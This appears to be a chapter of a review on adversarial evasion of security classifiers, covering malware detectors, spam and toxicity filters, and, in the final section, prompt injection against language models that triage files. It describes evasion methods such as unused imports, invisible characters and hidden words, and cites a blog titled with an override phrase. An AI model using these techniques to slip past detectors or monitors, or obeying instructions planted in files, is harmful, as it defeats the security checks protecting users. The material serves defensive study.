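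The attacker can use only the available transformations, which might mean adding code to an app but not removing any. The altered program *z′* must keep the meaning of the original *z*. Pierazzi and colleagues count the two as equivalent if they give the same results on every test in a chosen set. The altered program must also be plausible, so that a person who inspects it takes it for an ordinary program. Finally, it must survive preprocessing, which is any cleaning a defender does before classification, such as stripping out code that can never run. If *A* is the cleaning step, the attack needs *A*(*z′*) = *z′*.

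Preprocessing largely determines how long an attack keeps working. After an earlier attack on PDF detectors, researchers found that the presence of font objects had been critical to the verdict. Fonts have nothing to do with whether a file is malicious, so a defender who notices the problem can drop them during preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues consider an attack stronger if it doesn't rely on such features, though a detector that uses them remains exposed until someone notices.

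A real edit usually changes more of the vector than the attacker wanted. If δ is the intended change, the altered file has

φ(*z′*) = φ(*z*) + δ + η,

where η contains the side-effect features, the entries that change only because the file has to remain valid and realistic. Take the detector from the earlier example, in which twenty unused imports lowered a score from +2 to −2. Suppose that making room for them requires a new section, and that the detector's weights for the extra section and the larger file add 1.5. The score then ends at −0.5, which is still below a threshold of zero. If they add 2.5, it ends at +0.5 and the attack fails. Side effects can also lower the score, which helps the attacker. For software it is generally infeasible to calculate η in advance, so the attacker has to build the file and see what happens.

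Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some allowed change to a file's feature vector evades the classifier, so a detector that withstands every allowed change is also safe from real files. They also prove that an evasive change guarantees a real attack if the attacker can produce every allowed vector exactly. This is roughly true of images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but false of programs.

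To show that all four conditions can be met at scale, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector for Android apps. DREBIN is a linear scorer, and its features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses, components and so on. The data comprised about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The researchers assumed full knowledge of the detector and added pieces of real code from harmless apps to malicious ones, arranged so that the added code never ran. They attacked only malware that DREBIN already flagged, which was 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps. Every altered app that their software managed to build evaded detection. (The code-analysis tool crashed on some apps, and the success rate leaves those out.)

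They had the same success against Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. This protection is expected to reduce ordinary accuracy, and Sec-SVM flagged only 4,108 of the same 5,952 malicious apps before any attack. The attacker did have to change more features, but a single piece of borrowed code adds many at once, so the altered apps were not much larger or more complex than those that evaded plain DREBIN. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Counting changed features, a common way to measure attackers' effort, therefore overstated Sec-SVM's robustness.

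The evidence for the other conditions is more mixed. The added code never runs, so the malicious behaviour should be unchanged. The researchers checked that each altered app could be installed and started on an emulator, but they did not check every path through the app. They argue that the apps are plausible because the added code is real, and most of the apps' statistics fell within the range for harmless ones, but no analysts judged whether the apps were plausible.

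### A network that relied on the file header

MalConv is a neural network that detects malware from raw bytes, so it has no hand-made features for an attacker to target. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) showed that a few changes to a malicious file could get it past the network while the program kept working, though it was not clear why so few changes were enough.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, used feature attribution to explain a deep learning malware detector's predictions. This method scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction, and they added up the scores for each part of the file. Malicious content is normally in the code and data sections. The code section had a large influence, but the headers had more. Even parts of the old DOS header influenced the verdict, although those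 bytes are much the same in every Windows program and Windows doesn't use them.

Demetrio and colleagues then took 60 malicious files and changed up to 58 bytes in each, all in the DOS header. MalConv classified 52 of them as harmless. This is stronger evidence than the attributions alone, because it confirms that the bytes marked as influential did affect the classification. But the sample is small, and they report no comparison with random bytes in the same positions, so we can't tell how carefully an attacker would have to choose the new values.

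Demetrio and colleagues call the header features spurious, but in the terms used here, the experiment shows only that the features are non-robust. Testing whether they are also spurious would require files from another collection.

Demetrio and colleagues point out that the attack would not fool a human expert, who could replace the DOS header with a normal one. Software could do the same before classification, so the attack fails the preprocessing condition. Replacing the DOS header would not stop the network from relying on the other headers, some of which Windows needs to load the program.

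### The Cylance case

In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber reported a similar weakness in CylancePROTECT, a commercial BlackBerry product that used a neural network to decide whether programs were malicious. According to their report, *Cylance, I Kill You!*, the product turned each file into about 7,000 features and combined them into a score between −1 (malicious) and +1 (harmless). Many of the features depended on which text strings the file contained.

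Researchers tested a malware detector by adding strings from a popular video game to malicious files. The added text did nothing when the programs ran, but the detector's score for one well-known hacking tool rose from −0.85 to almost +1, where a higher score means a file is rated safer. In a larger test, the detector rated 88.5% of 384 malicious files as harmless after the change.

Skylight Cyber found that the product also kept a list of exceptions for particular families of programs, including this game. The researchers guessed, but could not confirm, that Cylance had added the exception after a false alarm and then retrained the model to classify the game correctly, which biased it towards the game's strings. If they were right, the strings were good evidence that a file was harmless until someone had a reason to copy them, because hardly any file except the game contained them.

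BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that it was a "universal bypass". It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company added tampering checks to the software that extracts features, and changed the model to detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

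The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass succeeded about 85% of the time according to the researchers and 50% of the time in Cylance's internal tests. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who wrote the notice, thought the difference hardly mattered because an attacker would need little effort in either case. They expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find. But they did not expect an easy solution, and thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. They inferred this from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder.

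The vendor said it had fully fixed the vulnerability by late July. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

This attack was crude by the standard of the four conditions. An analyst who looked at the strings would wonder why they were there, and a defender could ignore text that the program never uses. The attack worked because the product had no check for unused text at the time. The conditions are a better guide to how easily a defender can respond to an attack than to whether it will succeed today.

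### Adding imports

A program's imports are more closely related to its behaviour than its DOS header is. A program that imports file-encryption functions, for example, may well encrypt files. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, tested how many unused imports it takes to outweigh this evidence. They collected 3,799 Windows executables, 678 of them malicious and the rest from five categories of harmless software, such as office tools and multimedia programs. They represented each file by 2,713 binary features, one for each function imported anywhere in the collection, set to 1 if the file imported that function and 0 if not.

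The detector combined four classifiers by weighted vote and assigned each file to one of the six categories. Its recall was 87.5% before any attack. The researchers then changed zeros to ones in the vectors of malicious test files, but never the reverse. They chose which imports to add in three ways. The first was random selection. The second was to take the functions most common in the harmless category the file already most resembled. The third used a generative model, trained against an imitation of the detector, to rank the possible additions for each file. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the features and had similar training data, but did not know the detector's weights.

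The table shows the detector's recall after the additions, averaged over 20 runs with different random starts.

| Imports added | Chosen by the model | Most common in the harmless category | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 30 | 16% | 61% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

The 30% average varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for the most common imports. Counting the other 70% as successful attacks is also slightly misleading, because the detector had missed 12.5% of the malware before anyone changed it. The number it caught fell by about two-thirds with the model's choices and by about a fifth with the most common imports.

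Dautartas and colleagues emphasise that an attacker can choose how the detector misclassifies the malware. When the model chose 20 imports to add, 99% of the files that evaded detection were classified in the intended harmless category. But each file already resembled that category most, and even with random additions, 84% of the files that evaded detection were classified there. Using the model to choose the imports therefore made the result only somewhat more predictable.

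### Why the choice of imports matters

Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the detector was not responding to the number of imports. Random noise has a similarly small effect on a linear scorer, because most of the changes cancel. The rarity of most functions probably also contributed. The average file in each category imported only 2% to 5% of the 2,713 functions, so a function picked at random had usually appeared in few training files, and the detector had little basis for giving it much weight.

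It is more surprising that the most common harmless imports did so much worse than the model's choices. A function can be common in harmless software without being good evidence of it, because it may be just as common in malware. Suppose that 80% of office tools and 75% of malicious programs import a certain function. In a simple classifier that treats imports as independent, changing its entry from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds that the file is an office tool by

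(0.80 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (0.75 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.3.

If only 10% of office tools import a function, but just 0.5% of malware does, adding that function to a program multiplies the odds by about 22. These numbers are invented, but they show that a list of the most popular functions can miss the most influential ones, because a feature's weight depends on how much its frequency differs between the categories.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap this explains, because the two methods differed in other ways. The generative model chose imports for each file separately, while the list of common imports was the same for every file aimed at a given category. Some functions on that list may already have been in the file, in which case adding them changed nothing. A fixed list of the imports that best distinguish each harmless category from malware would have been a useful comparison. If such a list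 had done almost as well as the model, most of the detector's vulnerability would lie in a small set of heavily weighted features, and a defender would know which ones to examine.

All the original imports stayed in place, but the additions outweighed them in the detector's score. An analyst who had found functions for encrypting files and contacting a remote server would hardly be less suspicious because the program can also draw menus. Some detectors prevent this kind of evasion by never letting an added feature lower the score, although such designs can reduce recall and cause more false alarms.

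### Ten files on VirusTotal

The recall figures in the table come from altering vectors rather than the programs themselves. This probably matters little for a detector that looks only at imports, since it would ignore any other changes caused by rebuilding the file. Commercial products examine much more, so Dautartas and colleagues rebuilt ten malicious files and submitted the old and new versions to VirusTotal. They added 50 imports to each file, rather than the 20 in their headline result.

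On average, 48.7 of its antivirus engines flagged the original files and 22.3 flagged the altered ones. The reduction for individual files ranged from 31.4% to 75.0%, and at least 12 engines still flagged each altered file. Dautartas and colleagues conclude that import patterns contribute to the decisions of commercial engines.

The test doesn't establish this, though it may well be true, because rebuilding a file changed more than its list of imports. It also added two sections and altered how the program reached the functions it already used. Many antivirus engines recognize known malware partly by exact byte sequences or a fingerprint of the file, so they might have missed a rebuilt version whichever imports it contained. Separating these effects would have required a control file rebuilt in the same way but without the chosen imports. A second control with 50 random imports would have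 shown whether the choice mattered, but the researchers report neither control.

Earlier experiments give good reason to use random changes as a control, because detections can drop sharply even if the attacker's choice of changes contributes nothing. Košťál and Jureček describe tests of Gym-malware, a tool that learned by trial and error which changes would evade a detector. On one set of malware, its learned choices reduced the median number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file from 54 to 26, out of 65. Random choices from the same available changes reduced it to 16. A later tool, AMG, evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time, but it evaded commercial products on VirusTotal only 2.31% of the time on average, compared with 11.65% for random changes.

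The rebuilding could also have worked against the attack. Discussing an earlier attack on Windows detectors, Pierazzi and colleagues argue that rewriting a program's import table in this way leaves traces that simple analysis would flag, because malware authors already use the technique. Rebuilding may have led some engines to flag the files and others to miss them. The average of 22.3 engines combines the effect of the chosen imports with the effect of what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, and we do not know the size or direction of the second effect.

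Dautartas and colleagues don't report running the altered files either. They give a reasonable explanation of why the files should work, but a mistake in rebuilding can break a program. A broken file would no longer be useful malware, and an engine that briefly simulates a program's execution might find nothing harmful in it. In that case, a lower number of detections would be partly correct. Running both versions and comparing what they did, which is the usual check, would have addressed this.

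### Products that also watch behaviour

Many security products keep monitoring a program after it starts. If a change preserves the program's behaviour, the monitor can observe the same actions as before. A test that only scans files therefore can't measure how often the complete product would fail.

The difference may be large. Suppose a file scanner's recall falls from 87.5% to 30%, as it did with 20 imports, and a behaviour monitor catches 80% of whatever the scanner misses. The combined recall falls much less, from 97.5% to 86%, but the share of malware that gets past both layers rises more than fivefold, from 2.5% to 14%. The 80% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the monitor does equally well on altered and unaltered malware. It also counts a late detection as a success, even if the program has already stolen or encrypted some files.

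Dautartas and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour monitoring might still catch their altered files. VirusTotal can't show whether it would, because it records how engines classify a submitted file, not what the full product would do once the program ran on a customer's computer.

This was also part of the dispute over Cylance. BlackBerry pointed out that CylancePROTECT included defences for memory, scripts and devices, and that the company sold separate monitoring products. Skylight Cyber had also run altered programs on virtual machines with the product installed, and nothing blocked them. This is evidence that the other defences did not make up for the scanner's mistakes on those programs. But the researchers do not say how many programs they ran, so the 88.5% figure is best read as a result for the scanner alone. The CERT Coordination Center advised customers to add other layers of detection,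 such as scanning at the mail server, and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

Behaviour monitors also have a semantic gap, because they must turn observations into features. One common feature is the sequence of system functions a program calls while it runs. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an attack on such detectors that inserted extra calls which ran but accomplished nothing. They think a defender could identify these calls and filter them out before classification. Even without a filter, the attacker probably has less freedom here than with a file's unused parts, since the program must still make the harmful calls while it is being monitored.

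## Text classifiers and changes that readers ignore

People read past spelling mistakes, accept one word in place of another, and never see the character codes behind the letters or any text that the formatting hides. A sender can use any of these to change a classifier's input without changing what the reader understands.

These classifiers detect spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) or toxic comments. Many experiments instead use sentiment classifiers, which label reviews as positive or negative. Labelled reviews are plentiful, and almost anyone can judge whether an altered one is still favourable, though few people have a reason to disguise a film review.

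### One sentence through a tokeniser

Tokenisers usually keep common words whole, so "wonderful" in the review "The soup was wonderful, if a little salty" becomes one token. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bad Characters* that early models replaced any word missing from their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, while many modern models split words into shorter pieces that are in their vocabulary.

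Suppose a simplified classifier gives each token one weight, adds up the weights in a review, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. In this invented example, "wonderful" has a weight of +2.0, "little" −0.2 and "salty" −0.6, and all other words have a weight of zero.

| Change | What the reader sees | What replaces the token "wonderful" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | wonderful | nothing | +1.2 |
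| One letter swapped for a lookalike | wonderful | unknown | −0.8 |
| Two letters transposed | wondreful | won, d, re, ful | −0.5 |
| A synonym | glorious | glorious | −0.2 |
| Hidden words added elsewhere | wonderful | nothing, but the hidden words add −1.5 | −0.3 |

All four changes reverse the label, but a reader would call every version a positive review. In the lookalike version, the classifier loses the only word of praise and scores the rest, which is a complaint about salt. The four pieces of the misspelling have a combined weight of only +0.3, because few training reviews contained them in this order.

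A neural network also uses the surrounding tokens, so it may treat the pieces as the word "wonderful". This depends largely on how often similar spellings appeared in its training data.

### Characters that look the same

Because a lookalike letter has a different code, the tokeniser finds no match for the altered word. Boucher and colleagues tested lookalikes along with three other changes that readers can't see. Invisible characters take up no space on the screen but still have codes. Reordering uses control characters to display text in a different order from how it is stored. These characters exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear alongside English. Deletion adds letters followed by backspaces, so the letters disappear from the screen but remain in the classifier's input.

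The researchers allowed up to five such changes per text. Their software started with random changes, queried the classifier, and kept and recombined those that worked best. It had no access to the classifier's weights. On 250 toxic sentences from a Wikipedia dataset, lookalikes, reordering and deletion each made IBM's open-source toxicity classifier do much worse, by up to 75%. In one example, an insult's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the sentence looked the same on screen.

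Invisible characters had no effect on this classifier or on a second one, which sorted text into six emotions. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenisers probably ignored these characters, though the training data may have included them. If a tokeniser discards them, the model receives the same input as it would without the attack, so this routine processing step stops the attack regardless of what the model has learned.

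The other changes pushed the emotion classifier to a chosen label in up to 79.2% of attempts. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the researchers tried all six labels for each text, including the correct one. An accurate classifier would have given the chosen label in about a sixth of attempts with no attack.

In these tests, the attack worked almost as well when the attacker saw only the model's verdicts. On a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with access to the model's probabilities and 79.6% with only its chosen label. The attacker could make unlimited queries, which probably helped.

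Criminals were using such characters before researchers measured their effect. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among the developers of SpamAssassin, a spam filter, about zero-width characters in sextortion scams. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security firm Avanan found phishing emails later in 2018 that got past Microsoft's protections for Office 365 because their malicious links contained zero-width characters. Ordinary English text rarely needs these characters, so software can usually remove them before classification.

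### Misspellings

A reader who sees "wondreful" in a restaurant review easily corrects it to "wonderful", because the context suggests praise and all the right letters are there. A classifier that wasn't trained on such misspellings has no step for correcting them. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) explains that attackers choose misspellings that the model won't recognize but people will easily correct, and that the meaning survives as long as readers can still tell which word was intended.

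These attacks can be very effective. One that combined misspellings with changes of wording fooled a sentiment classifier on 86.7% of film reviews after altering 6.9% of the words, according to a comparison by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

An odd spelling may not evade a filter for long, because the spelling can itself become a feature. If a disguised drug name appears almost only in spam, a filter that retrains on recent mail will treat it as stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary spelling, which pharmacists also use. *Perturbations in the Wild* applied the same idea to toxic comments, using misspellings from text that people had written. A classifier trained on these misspellings handled variant spellings in human-written toxic text better than Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector.

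Readers can also see a misspelling, and how much this matters depends on the message. An insult with a letter out of place is still insulting, but a phishing email that claims to come from a bank may fail because of the same mistake, even though the recipient understands every word.

### Synonyms

People treat "film" and "movie" as interchangeable in most reviews. A model represents each word with a separate list of numbers, learned from the sentences in which the word appeared. The lists are usually similar, but a small difference can change the prediction if the text is close to the model's decision boundary. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a review advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched the predicted sentiment from negative to positive.

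Jin and colleagues built TextFooler, a program that searches for such substitutions automatically. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's score. Starting with the most influential word, it tries replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and rejects any that change the sentence too much according to an automatic measure of similarity. It stops when the classifier's label changes.

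The main target was BERT, a neural network that learns from a large body of general text before training on a particular task. The table gives its accuracy on samples of 1,000 texts.

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
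| News, by topic | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| News, real or fake | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

The choice of words matters, as the choice of imports did for malware. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the Movie Review sentences at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The attack needed many queries, an average of 1,134 per IMDB review.

An attacker who couldn't query the target would have done much worse. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one model and tested them on two others, which still classified between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly. Attacks on image classifiers often transferred to other models, but TextFooler stops as soon as it has fooled the model it is attacking, so its changes may be too small to transfer.

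Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real, which is what a publisher of fake news would want. Averaging the results for both directions can therefore make a detector look weaker than it is against its likely attackers. For security, the useful figure is how often harmful inputs pass as harmless.

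### Words added for the filter

A spammer can leave the offer unchanged and add words that usually appear in legitimate mail. A reader interested in the offer skips an irrelevant paragraph at the end, but a filter that adds up word weights counts all of it, wherever it appears. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measures how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter.

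Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. Both filters scored a message by adding up the weights of the features it contained, out of nearly 290,000 possible features. The naive Bayes filter set each weight separately, from how often the feature appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter set all its weights together to predict the labels. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that 10% of legitimate mail was classified as spam. That rate is far too high for a real mailbox, though they attribute some of it to users' labelling mistakes.

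They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights totalled −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how many words this took. For the two methods based on samples of English, it gives the result with the most effective sample.

| How the attacker chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
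|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Made things worse | Made things worse |
| Most common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by querying the filter | 59 | 20 |
| Best words found by querying the filter | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words backfired because spammers already padded their messages with them, so the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Common words helped only a little because most are also common in spam. Choosing words by comparing their frequencies in English and in spam worked much better and required only public samples of both. Dautartas and colleagues had no such comparison in their experiment on imports. For spam, at least, a fixed list of distinguishing features gave the attacker much of the benefit without any queries to the filter.

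Finding the best words took more than 60,000 queries on average, compared with 3,000 to 4,300 for the first good ones. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get ten million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail and missed 31% less spam. It was also easier to evade with queries, because it gave some words very large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, so adding the word with that weight moved a typical spam message almost two-thirds of the way to being classified as legitimate. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13. When the maximum entropy filter was trained to prefer smaller weights, the attacker needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still the more vulnerable filter.

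Retraining helped much more. Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words to each spam message from a list of 1,000 good words. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% or 87% less spam than before, depending on how the attacker had found the words, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally, because the words were no longer evidence of legitimate mail once spammers overused them. But the attacker in this test had no chance to look for new words, and Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than an attacker can find them.

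The extra words can be hidden from the reader. An email can contain HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which can keep text from being displayed. A filter that extracts all the text from the HTML still receives the hidden words. Spammers have also used HTML to hide words from filters but not from readers. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) describes how they did this with incriminating words, such as the names of drugs.

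How much an added word helps a spammer also depends on how the filter counts repeated words. According to Virus Bulletin, SpamBayes ignored repetitions within a message, while POPFile counted every occurrence. If a word has a weight of −0.1, repeating it 20 times lowers a SpamBayes-style score by 0.1 and a POPFile-style score by 2. People would find the twentieth repetition no more reassuring than the first. If the filter is a language model that can follow instructions, hidden text may act as a command as well as evidence.

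### Whether the meaning survives

Unlike changes to invisible characters, changing a word can affect what a reader understands. Jin and colleagues had human judges check TextFooler's output, with two judges for each task. On 100 altered Movie Review sentences, the judges' labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time. The judges also rated each altered sentence as similar to its original, ambiguous or dissimilar, and the average rating was 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

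Morris and colleagues thought that asking about similarity was too lenient, because sentences that differ by only a few words can seem similar even if they mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's output averaged 3.28, and that of an earlier program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", for example, and a classifier that changes its label from positive to negative in response has hardly made a mistake.

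Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity for both words and sentences to levels that matched people's judgements, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Texts | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
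| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Removing that limit raised the success rate on Yelp back to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. The lower rates don't measure how many of TextFooler's original successes people would accept, because an automatic limit strict enough to exclude most bad substitutions also excludes some good ones. A person writing by hand could also use paraphrases that the program never considers. Still, the results show that automatic synonym attacks owed most of their apparent success to loose standards.

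Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine programs that replace words. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words, and all the altered ones had fooled a sentiment classifier. Participants labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 88.8% of the originals. They suspected 60.3% of the altered texts, but also 21.4% of the originals, of having been altered by a computer.

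Participants gave the correct label only 55.4% of the time for text altered by two of the programs, BAE and CLARE, which is not much better than chance. For text altered by TextFooler they were correct 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result for unaltered text. BAE and CLARE both use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, but a word can fit and still reverse the opinion, as when "the soup was wonderful" becomes "the soup was awful".

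This last result is compatible with that of Morris and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict, because the studies measured different things. A review can remain favourable after its details have become strange or wrong. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked directly whether the meaning had survived, TextFooler averaged only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. Its changes therefore mostly preserve the label that a sentiment classifier has to predict, but not the sentence's full meaning.

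The attack's success rate therefore depends on what the attacker needs. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler fooled BERT 86.6% of the time on the Movie Review sentences. If readers only have to recognize the sentiment, this figure hardly changes. If they must also believe that a person wrote the text, only 38.5% of TextFooler's output qualifies, which would reduce the rate to about a third. Under the strict limits on meaning and grammar, the rate was 10.6%. The estimate of a third is rough because it combines studies that used different models and text samples.

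Someone posting abuse may need to meet only the first standard. A phishing email has to convince its recipient, so it must come closer to the second, and its link and instructions must stay unchanged. But even a 10% success rate could be useful to a spammer, who can discard the failures and send the successful version to millions of people.

Dyrmishi and colleagues may also have overestimated how suspicious ordinary readers are. The questionnaire began by explaining what computer-altered text was and asked about it after every example. People skimming their mail have no such prompt. But participants also had no sender's name or earlier correspondence to compare with the text. In a real email, either might make a clumsy phrase more suspicious.

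### Newer classifiers

The figures so far come from filters trained on mail from 2004 and from neural networks of roughly 2018 to 2023. They do not form a trend, because the tasks, the permitted changes and the attackers' access all differed. The closest to a trend is in the work of Jin and colleagues, who attacked BERT and two older kinds of network with the same program. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 13.6%, while the older networks scored 0.0% and 0.3%. BERT was harder to fool, but a filter with such low accuracy under attack would be of little practical use.

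Larger language models can classify text from a written instruction, without training on labelled examples. In *Rigorous Evaluation*, Gniewkowski (2025) attacked ChatGPT, LLaMA and OpenChat used this way, along with conventional classifiers. The method uses feature attribution to find the words that most influence a decision and changes only those, while trying to preserve meaning and grammar. Extending word-level attacks to these newer classifiers does not by itself show how far the attacks' effect has shrunk since BERT. Measuring that would require testing old and new models on the same texts, with the same limits on changes, and having people check the altered versions each time.

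Classifiers may not have improved equally against all four kinds of change. A few lines of code can remove invisible characters, without a better model. Larger models were probably trained on many more misspellings and rare synonyms, which should help with both. Added text is a different problem, because a filter that assesses a whole message has to weight every part of it, including parts a reader may never see.

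### Confident predictions from meaningless text

In all these attacks, the classifier's label changes but the reader still understands the text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input until they could remove no more without changing the model's prediction. Often only one or two words remained, and the text looked like nonsense. The models were as confident in their original predictions as before, while people became less accurate when they saw the reduced versions. This happened on several tasks, including sentiment analysis.

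A classifier that adds up word weights can give a meaningless remnant of a review the same score as the full text. Suppose "soup" appears slightly more often in good restaurant reviews than in bad ones and so has a weight of +0.5. If the other words in a review containing "soup" also total +0.5, the review scores +1.0. Removing words with negative weights raises the score, and removing some with positive weights brings it back down. This process could leave only "soup" and one other word of no obvious relevance, which would still score +1.0 even though a person would say they express no opinion.

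Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to poor estimates of uncertainty. A sentiment model has to divide its probability between the available labels, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to give uncertain predictions for text that fits none of them. They reduced the problem by further training the models to make their predictions as uncertain as possible on the shortened inputs. Without a correction like this, a spam filter's score of 99% may depend on only two or three words of the message.

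## Language models that judge files and messages

The detectors in the earlier sections give a score or a label but don't describe what a program does. A large language model can often summarise what a script downloads and where it sends data. Security companies now use such models for triage, the first sorting of files and messages into those to clear, block or pass to an analyst. A model's verdict depends partly on names, comments and how much other code surrounds the harmful part, so an attacker may be able to change it by adding unused imports or renaming a section. These edits would have little effect if the verdict followed from an accurate summary of the program.

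### Whether a description is enough

Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, tested whether models could recognise that a program still does the same thing after a routine rewrite, such as replacing a calculation with its result. The models were wrong in about 41% of cases without context and 29% with a simple generic context, compared with 50% for random guessing.

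*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) found that rewriting code without changing what it does changed models' predictions by up to 70%, and that renaming variables consistently had a large effect. Both tests date from spring 2025, and current models probably do better, but a malware author still chooses the names in the code. People rely on names too. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) cites research in which misleading cues gave programmers a false first impression of a program, but an analyst who suspects the author can decide to disregard the names.

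In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tested more directly whether a description can support a verdict. Six language models received the same evidence about each of 1,195 Windows and Linux programs and used it in two ways. In one, the model labelled the program directly. In the other, it listed claims about the program, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula added them up. The direct labels were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

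Either the direct verdicts drew on evidence that the claims left out, or the formula used the claims poorly. Choi set the category weights by hand and limits the conclusion to this formula and these categories. In this formula, a claim of suspicious function use at severity 3 adds 2.2 to the score, while a "benign indicator", such as a known publisher, subtracts up to 2.25. If the model turns a reassuring detail into a claim, it can therefore cancel an alarming one, much as unused imports did.

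A language model's ability to describe code doesn't make it better at detecting malware than older classifiers. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) describes a system in which a model inspects about 40 of the roughly 1,000 functions in an average program. The best model flagged 65% of malware, referred 12% for further analysis, and cleared the remaining 23%. It also cleared 94% of harmless files. The decision-tree model that Joyce and colleagues trained on EMBER2024 caught about 94% of malware with 1% false alarms, but it was tested on different files, so the results are only loosely comparable.

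### The file and the question arrive together

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the contents of the file as a single sequence of tokens, so a comment that never runs can still influence it. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that a sentence in the file that resembles an instruction may work as one. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to change what the model does.

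Developers try to keep the parts of a prompt separate by labelling them. Choi's prompts, for example, marked text from the program as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. These labels are tokens like the rest of the prompt, and the model has to learn to give them priority over everything else.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well chat models distinguish five roles, each marked by a label: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its answers, and data from outside tools. They put identical passages of web text under each label and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

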